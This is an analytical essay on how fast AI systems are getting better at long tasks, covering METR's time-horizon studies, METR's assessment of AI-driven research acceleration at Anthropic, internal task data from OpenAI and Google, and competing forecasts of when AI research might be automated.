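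A better generalization might be that AI progresses fastest when developers can easily produce a lot of reliable feedback, for example with a program that checks answers. If models became good enough at judging answers to replace such a program, progress on judgment-based work could speed up. This is one reason it matters that they score philosophical arguments poorly.

### A fixed lag or a widening gap?

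Suppose a field is 50 times behind software, as computer use was in METR's study. The time it needs to reach software's present horizon depends on how fast its own horizon grows:

| Doubling time in the slower field | Time to lengthen its horizon 50-fold |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.9 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 years |
| 20 months | 9.4 years |

If software also doubles every four months, only the first of these rates keeps the lag fixed.

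Computer use is the best evidence that other work follows software at a fixed lag, because its horizon was much shorter than software's but grew about as fast. Tesla's self-driving software is the clearest case of a widening gap, though the data come from one company's product. METR has no trend for most physical work. In its January note, METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Reaching an eight-hour horizon from there would take 2.6 years if the horizon doubled every four months and 13 years if it doubled every 20, and one measurement isn't enough to tell which rate is closer.

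METR said in 2025 that it didn't know whether AI performance on real tasks lags behind benchmark performance by a constant factor or improves at a slower rate. The evidence since then hasn't settled the question for judgment-based work. Grades for evaluation design rose within a year, which counts against the idea that models have stopped improving, but the grades don't show how fast models are improving. Naam uses internal records from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

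For forecasts of when AI research will be automated, the fields where AI lags may matter more than the average. METR expects the date to depend on the skills that AI masters last, so an agent that writes all the code but can't choose a worthwhile experiment would still need human researchers. Of the fields in METR's nine-benchmark study, only computer use had clearly short horizons, and one field is too little evidence to say whether AI's weakest skills usually catch up.

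## What do AI companies' own records show?

METR's two findings from 2025 were indirect evidence of how much AI speeds up the companies that build it, which METR could not measure at the time. More direct evidence came in autumn 2026, when METR published the results of eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google released figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their own companies.

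The companies' records seem to conflict much as the 2025 findings did. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. But by one analyst's reading, AI at OpenAI and Google succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes or less.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November and covers work done between 12 August and 29 October. According to thezvi, a newsletter that quotes the report at length, the information METR could see included data on computing power, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, as well as benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR also interviewed about 15 members of staff. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

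Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR had reasons to expect a smaller speedup, since improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and progress depends so heavily on computing power that other inputs would have to grow a great deal to speed it up noticeably. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

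The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affect this estimate a lot. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR's includes newer models that only Anthropic's staff could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

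The unreleased models also help to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. If an index normally rises by ten points a year and one unusually good model adds another nine, the index gains 19 points that year, 1.9 times the usual amount, but only ten the next year. The public models alone could reasonably be read as showing a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate. Brinsa reports that the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible.

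### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR ruled out one rival explanation, weighed several others, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

METR ruled out computing power as the explanation for the faster rate of progress. Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year, but a steady increase would produce steady progress. Computing power could explain the faster rate only if the amount used for training had grown faster than before, and METR was confident that it had not.

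METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more of them. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

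The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of the research. If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the rate would have been about 1.2, so AI makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. People still do much of the work. METR learned in interviews that AI mainly assists researchers, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did describe "signs of life" there.

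METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and it does not consider its current view reliable.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where its conclusions depended on that evidence but could not describe all of it. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

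This affects the 80% figure more than the 1.9 figure, because outsiders can examine how AECI scores changed over time but can't repeat METR's weighing of AI against hiring and other causes. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator with the same documents might well have reached a different percentage.

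Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that an account of what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious argument if the speedup is as dangerous as METR fears, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument.

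Anthropic had an incentive to report that AI was speeding up its research, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and rapid progress appeals to investors. But its safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research, which gave it a reason to prefer a low estimate. In August, the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same document, Brinsa reports, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

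KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

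One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic while the two organizations were in contact, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticizes redactions, which is a reason to take its complaints about them seriously.

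### Twelve times as productive?

In October, Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, with the best internal model as they would have been without AI. That is much higher than METR's figure, and double what the employees had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's chat system. METR gave it very little weight because people put little effort into answering, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company as much. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had also believed that AI saved them time when it slowed them down.

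Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, it could be consistent with METR's estimate. Suppose staff work takes up 55% of the time needed to produce a better model, and waiting for experiments and training runs takes up the other 45%. If AI makes the staff work 12 times as fast, the total time falls to 45% + 55%/12, or just under 50%, so the company produces the better model about twice as fast. Nobody has published the real proportions, but at any company that needs long training runs, the time spent waiting for them must limit the overall gain.

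Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised a similar problem with an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, the claim would mean that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if each technical employee worked four times as fast. The post's author would expect advanced AI much sooner if that were true, but found it unclear what Anthropic had meant.

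METR has also objected to a staff survey that pointed in the opposite direction, which Anthropic had used to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. In May, METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

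Records of code do not depend on anyone's memory, but they can exaggerate productivity gains. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him, and the assumption about the code is the obvious weak point.

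### Is the index a fair measure of progress?

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate moved between 1.1 and 2.9. Most versions of the assumption fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection to general measures of AI matters here, because comparing two growth rates depends on whether a point on the index means the same thing at the top as at the bottom. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's models score near the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes the top of the scale harder to calibrate.

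Anthropic may also have been catching up. If a company falls behind and then recovers, its models will improve faster during the recovery than they did before, even if the best models in the industry improve at a constant rate. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR says the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also lists an unusually slow period before late 2025 among the reasons its main estimate could be too high.

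In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam says he thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration was catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This contradicts METR's finding on computing power less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for *training*. A company can also spend more on researchers, data and experiments, and Anthropic's own staff named hiring as one of the causes.

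Spending and AI partly overlap as explanations, because a company that spends more on running AI agents is also using more AI. According to Naam, Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's attribution has some advantage because METR had company data that outside economists lack, but the redactions make it impossible to tell how large that advantage is.

The index is also limited because it measures performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR warns that it may therefore exaggerate general improvement. But METR also mentions evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects.

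### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam, who writes about technology on Substack, prefers to look at what AI does on real tasks inside the companies. In September, OpenAI published AI's monthly success rates on internal research tasks of different lengths from January to July 2026. In November, it released an update with more detail, a revised method and a longer series. Google published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon.

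Naam uses these data to derive an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He finds that the models' benchmark scores would predict horizons 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Those multiples imply predicted horizons of about nine hours and six hours, respectively.

Those longer horizons are predictions from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements. Naam's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, and the prediction for OpenAI's model extrapolates to a little more than twice that. On a curve like the one in the earlier worked example (β = 0.7), an 80% horizon of nine hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 36 hours, well beyond the 16 hours at which METR stops considering its task suite reliable.

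Extrapolation isn't the main source of the discrepancy, though, because four hours is still 15 times as long as 16 minutes and about 27 times as long as nine minutes. The comparison mixes models from different companies, but a gap that large needs an explanation besides extrapolation.

Naam raised OpenAI's time horizon to 16 minutes because researchers sometimes give AI ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the tools it relies on sometimes break. OpenAI's own data therefore imply a horizon of less than 16 minutes. Naam describes no such correction to Google's figure of nine minutes, so the gap between the two is poor evidence that OpenAI's models are better at real work.

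Corrections of this kind can have a large effect on an 80% horizon. Suppose that 10% of tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the AI must then succeed on 89% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.7, possible tasks have to be half as long for it to succeed on 89% of them instead of 80%, so the impossible tasks halve its measured horizon. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam says the uncertainty about his adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions, and halving a 33-fold gap would still leave one of more than 16-fold.

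The definition of success can matter as much. METR's agents work alone, but an agent inside a company works for someone who can interrupt and correct it. Such an agent might complete 70% of half-hour tasks alone and another 15% after one correction. Half an hour would then fall within its 80% time horizon only if corrected attempts counted as successes.

METR also times skilled outsiders instead of people who know the code. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference from this, which would leave a factor of three or four of the 30- to 40-fold gap unexplained. Stricter grading could account for the rest, since METR found a sevenfold difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. These causes overlap, and nobody has measured any of them on OpenAI's or Google's tasks, but together they make a gap this large unsurprising.

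### Is the gap getting wider?

Naam notes that exponential growth soon closes even a hundredfold gap, because that is only about seven doublings. His claim that the gap is growing is therefore more important. If benchmark horizons doubled every four months and real-task horizons every eight, the gap would double every eight months.

The evidence for this is limited so far. Google has published data for only one period, so OpenAI is the only source of a trend. Naam relies on the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. At the recent benchmark rate, the horizon would have doubled about once in those four months. He may be right that this didn't happen on real tasks, but a single missing doubling is hard to distinguish from the effect of a change in the tasks.

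The tasks probably did change, because people give harder work to an assistant that has improved. In a hypothetical example, a model succeeds on 80% of the 16-minute tasks that researchers give it in June. By October its horizon on the same kind of task has doubled, and with a slope of 0.7 its success rate on the 16-minute tasks has risen to 89%. But researchers now also give it harder tasks. If a third of its tasks are harder ones and it succeeds on 62% of those, its overall success rate is still 80%, and its measured horizon hasn't changed.

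Selection can also make AI look better than it is. Researchers may never give AI the tasks they expect it to fail at, so the figures may leave out much of the work it cannot do. This would make the measured horizon too long in any month. It would also make the horizon appear to grow more slowly than it does, since researchers hand over more of these tasks as they come to trust the model.

The best check would be for a company to run each new model on the same saved set of internal tasks and have the same people grade the results. Until a company does that, Naam's data are good evidence that models can still reliably do only short stretches of real work on their own, and weaker evidence about how fast those stretches are getting longer.

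### A faster company with short-horizon agents

An AI with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes could still double the rate of progress, because it does not have to finish long tasks alone to save a researcher time. In a hypothetical working day, a researcher spends three hours deciding what to try, reading results and talking to colleagues, and five hours on 20 programming tasks that take 15 minutes each. If an agent completes 80% of those tasks, the researcher can do the other four by hand in an hour.

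| Time to instruct and check the agent, per piece | Time spent on the 20 pieces | Whole day's work | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 5 hours | 8 hours | none |
| 3 minutes | 2 hours | 5 hours | 1.6 times |
| 10 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes | 7 hours 20 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 13 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | slightly slower |

The same short-horizon agent can speed a researcher up considerably or slow them down, depending on how long it takes to supervise. The developers in METR's 2025 trial roughly matched the last row. A company with better models, tools built for its own code and staff who have used them for a year may be closer to the second row.

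The researcher can also gain from longer tasks that the agent completes less often, as long as failed attempts are quick to discard.

Both findings could also be true if the speedup is limited to tasks with clear answers, which are what the AECI measures. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast as before at those tasks but no faster at ordinary research. METR's estimate would then describe progress on benchmarks, while Naam's reading of OpenAI's data would describe the progress that matters. METR says it does not know how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-specified work.

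The published records are not enough to show which of these accounts is right, partly because they come from different companies. METR measured acceleration at Anthropic, which has not released real-task data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam calls that irresponsible. Success rates on Anthropic's own research tasks over the past two years would be the most direct test.

The first account better fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR, since they described AI mainly as an assistant that lets them try more ideas. It also implies a limit on the speedup. In the invented day, the researcher would still have three hours of work even if an agent did all 20 pieces instantly and perfectly, so they could be at most 2.7 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would also have to take over much of the deciding and interpreting, in projects that last far longer than 16 minutes.

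## How do forecasters get from these findings to a date?

The argument that AI will soon automate AI research usually rests on four premises, though few people state all of them:

1. Time horizons will keep growing at about their recent rate.
2. At some horizon, AI can do AI research without people.
3. AI is worse at real research than at test tasks by a fixed factor, so the gap delays the date but doesn't slow the growth.
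4. AI speeds up its own development along the way, so later doublings take less time than earlier ones.

The first three are enough to calculate a date, and the fourth makes it earlier. Most people who expect a later date accept that horizons have grown quickly on tests. They doubt that the growth carries over to real research, that a long horizon would be enough, or that the growth will last.

### The arithmetic

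METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. If it was exactly 16 hours, and automated research requires a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, the horizon must double log₂(167/16), or 3.4, times. If AI's horizon is also a hundred times shorter on real research than on tests, it must double another log₂(100), or 6.6, times.

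| Distance to cover | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 16 to 167 hours | 3.4 | 12 months (March 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| A fixed hundredfold gap | 6.6 | 24 months | 46 months |
| Both | 10 | 36 months (March 2029) | 70 months (early 2032) |

The forecast date varies by almost five years depending on the doubling time and the gap, even with the same starting point and target. Raising the target from a month of work to a year also adds 3.6 doublings, which take 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one.

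A hundredfold gap is larger than the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps that Naam derives for OpenAI and Google. If the gap stays fixed, even one that large only delays the date. If it grows, the doubling time on tests no longer gives the doubling time on real work, so forecasters can't use it to calculate a date. Ten doublings would take almost 17 years at the 20-month rate of Tesla's driving software, and the date would never come if growth on real work stopped.

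METR's March 2025 extrapolation used only the first two premises. Going from a one-hour horizon in February 2025 to a one-month horizon is 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 52 months and ends in mid-2029. METR was fairly confident that the rate was between one and four doublings a year, so it expected agents to handle many week-long tasks in two to four years. It noted that fitting the trend to 2024 and 2025 alone would bring the date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. METR did not allow for a gap between tests and real work, or for AI speeding up its own development.

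### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, has used all four premises and changed its mind about most of them. In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a scenario in which agents automate programming and then AI research during 2027, setting off an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in AI progress). The title was not quite a forecast, since the authors' median dates were 2028 or later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

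The group forecasts several milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a *superhuman AI researcher*, a company would rather keep the AI and fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. This second milestone is harder, which makes the sequence of forecasts more striking:

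| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated AI research | 2027 in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to a change in the fourth premise, as the group now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The May 2031 date comes from 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), which also gives July 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own median for the automated coder was earlier, late 2029.

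By April 2026 his median had moved to mid-2028. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months. It also now thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year of work, down from three.

Those two changes alone aren't enough to produce a date of mid-2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026. A year of work is roughly 2,000 hours, which is 10.7 doublings longer. At 4.25 months per doubling, the horizon would reach that length in 46 months, in December 2029.

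Faster-than-exponential growth can account for the missing year and a half. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.25 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The same 10.7 doublings then take 29 months and end in July 2028. Under this assumption, the required horizon has little effect on the date, since a horizon of three years of work would arrive only two months after a horizon of one year. Even an infinite horizon would arrive within 43 months, because the doubling times add up to a finite total (4.25/0.1 = 42.5 months).

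The 10% is invented, but forecasts of short timelines depend heavily on some assumption of this kind. One argument for it is that a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so the step from one year to two may need less new skill than the step from one hour to two. The horizon data can't confirm this, since Moss found that several growth paths fit the data about equally well.

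### From horizons to uplift

In August 2026 the group mostly stopped relying on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave two reasons. They didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how far growth would outpace an exponential, which led to vastly different dates.

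Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially:

months remaining = D · log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the uplift at which coding is fully automated, and five months for the doubling time of the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

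Kokotajlo treated the 4% time saving among new recruits in METR's second developer experiment as something like a lower bound, which gives an uplift of 1.04. If the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, it takes almost 45 months to grow from 0.04 to the required 19, which moves his date to spring 2030. On that assumption, even the least favourable reading of the experiment delays his date by only two years.

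That doubling time is the weaker input. Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at 1.25 in one poll and at 4 in another seven months later. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings. Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that a constant bias wouldn't affect the growth rate.

He is right if people exaggerate the *gain* by a constant factor. But the first trial suggests that they exaggerate their speed instead, since its developers overestimated theirs by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing both poll results by 1.5 gives 0.83 and 2.67. The first is a slowdown, so the gain is negative and has no doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is more cautious than the polls imply, partly because he defers to colleagues who think growth is slower, so it rests more on judgment than on measurement.

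Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated from company revenue. Kokotajlo found it striking that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the parameters before working out the results, which gives some protection against choosing them to fit a preferred date. But his three guesses aren't independent, because the trends are related and his general sense of how fast AI is moving influences each guess. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

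### The forecast of November 2026

Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's view more than any other piece of evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from the report that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

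They reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
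| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

A further model, by Tom Davidson, puts superintelligence about a year away if better software can drive the explosion without more chips.

The methods share their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Most of the table's estimates rely on the speedup that METR inferred at Anthropic, Anthropic's figures on automation, and its employees' reports. None of the simple extrapolations uses METR's time horizon. The time-horizon chart started much of this debate, but the best-known forecast of short timelines now barely uses it and relies instead on measures of how much AI helps researchers.

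The February date in the last row also needs care. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026, so the date comes from a small set of unusual simulated futures. The new evidence had also just made the model itself look wrong. The dates became later when the group also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May. The group looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

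Some people with short timelines think the group now expects advanced AI too soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Two other routes to an early date

According to an argument that circulated in early 2026, growth in METR's time horizon should slow to its old rate in 2026 or 2027. The recent trend is a doubling every 3.5 months, which multiplies the horizon by about ten a year, compared with a little over three at the old rate. On this argument, much of the speedup came from reinforcement learning. Companies had spent so little on it that they could increase that spending very quickly, but once it takes up a large share of their computing power, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power.

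Timelines are still short, because two years of fast growth produce as much progress as four years at the old rate. If the fast growth lasted through 2027, models would reach time horizons of about six months in early 2028. Under this argument, that would be enough to double the speed of AI research. The argument's median forecast for general human-level AI was three years away.

If doubling times returned to seven months in January 2027, the first table's date for a one-month horizon on tests would slip only from March to May 2027. With a fixed hundredfold gap, its date for the same horizon on real work would slip from March 2029 to spring 2031. A slowdown in 2027 would therefore push back the dates of forecasters who accept a large gap much more than the dates of those who don't.

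The argument already looks wrong about how horizons relate to research speed. METR found roughly doubled progress at Anthropic in October 2026, long before anyone had measured a horizon near six months. Either much shorter horizons are enough for a large speedup, or the doubling on tests overstates the speedup in research.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that most AI research is routine engineering, such as debugging and adjusting parameters, which models already do well. He doesn't try to name a sufficient horizon. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), he puts the chance that an AI will train a more powerful successor with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028.

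One of Clark's examples is a test in which a model must speed up a training program for a small language model. The average speedup achieved by Anthropic's models rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The task has a clear score and quick feedback, which is the kind AI does best on. Clark acknowledges that AI has not yet produced a new idea on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. His forecast depends on how far research can go without such ideas.

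### The case for later dates

People who expect longer timelines give METR's developer trial more weight because it tested usefulness on real projects, which is where automated research would have to work. They treat a model's time horizon as a prediction of how useful the model will be, and the trial as a case where that prediction failed.

The same people discount self-reports, which several of the November methods rely on. If Anthropic's reported twelvefold productivity were overstated by a factor of 1.5, as in the trial, the true figure would still be eightfold. But the developers in the trial believed they had saved 20% of their time. Nobody has measured the error for people who believe they are 12 times as productive, and it could be much larger.

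A third reason is that reliability and judgment may be separate obstacles that progress on task length doesn't remove. Suppose that automated research needs long horizons, high reliability and good research judgment, and that each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance of having all three by then is 12.5% if they arrive independently and 50% if they always arrive together. Much of the disagreement about dates is about how closely progress in these skills is linked.

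The evidence on models' judgment is mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions, on tasks with checkable answers. METR's staff, however, judged evaluations designed by newer models to be borderline at best. If good judgment on checkable questions carries over to other questions, the skills are probably close together, but METR's result is a reason to doubt that it does.

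In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different kind of argument, based on slow adoption. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it, and they expect AI to change the economy at a similar pace. Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, says in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) that many people moved their dates later during 2025 as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. He also says that enormous inertia in the real world will delay full social change.

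This argument is strong for the economy but weaker for AI research. A hospital may take ten years to change how it works, but AI companies start using their own models before anyone else can. AI research could therefore speed up even if the argument is right about jobs in general. The argument applies to AI research only to the extent that AI companies also have to reorganize their work before better models help them.

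AI companies face limits on computing power. Toby Ord attributes much of the recent progress to models using more computing power on each task, which makes every further gain more expensive, and he expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. Companies also can't keep buying chips at the recent rate for long, since a few more years of it would cost trillions of dollars. The main reply is that better AI brings in more revenue to pay for chips, which postpones the limit for as long as revenue keeps pace with spending.

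Expert surveys give a sense of how unusual the short forecasts are. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other forecasting questions.

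That definition roughly describes AI that can automate all white-collar work, and the AI Futures forecasters give at least a 35% chance of such AI before 2028. The difference in wording can't explain a disagreement of about 20 years. The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, but most of the disagreement existed long before that report.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Economists have given the fourth premise the most careful treatment. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep speeding up with a fixed number of researchers and chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Two of them work at METR, and they explained in a METR note (2026) that they want to know whether to expect capabilities to accelerate.

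Their basic model is a loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same computing power, the more capable AI does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. An elasticity gives the strength of each link, as the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities exceeds one:

- the long-run response of algorithms to research effort
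- the response of research effort to AI capability
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms

In other industries, the usual obstacle is that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more researchers. Automating research therefore does not guarantee explosive progress. Even if machines did all the work, progress could still slow down if each improvement made the next one much harder.

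Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, so they conclude the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself at present.

A loop below the threshold can still add a lot to algorithmic progress. At 9%, the product of the elasticities is about 0.6. If it stays there, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. In the long run, growing numbers of researchers and chips would therefore produce about two and a half times as much algorithmic progress as without the loop. METR's twofold acceleration at Anthropic is compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself, so it is not by itself a sign that an explosion has begun.

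The total also rises steeply near the threshold. At 12% a point, the product is about 0.8 and the total is 5% instead of 2.5%. At 15%, the series no longer has a finite sum. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing recently and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

Both numbers are rough. The 9% may be too high because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. The paper also predates METR's report on Anthropic, which might have raised the estimate.

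Even a loop above the threshold might produce only what the paper calls a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper lowers the total cost by 45%, and making it free lowers the total by 50%. Further progress then depends on the process AI can't improve. Experiments could impose a similar limit, because a cleverer AI may still have to wait for results. By one estimate the paper cites, experiments and other work outside the final training runs took up 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024.

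The paper separates the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter to the economy. Progress on the narrow skills could accelerate without faster progress on the broad ones, because algorithms are easier to test than much other work. AI research would then speed up as the short forecasts predict, but without the automation of all white-collar work that they expect a few months later.

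### How the early readings fared

METR's original trend was too slow. It implied a time horizon of about 3.6 hours by March 2026, but METR found at least 16 hours, which the trend would not have reached until June 2027. METR had stated a range of one to four doublings a year, which implied a horizon of two to 20 hours by March 2026. The result is near the top of that range.

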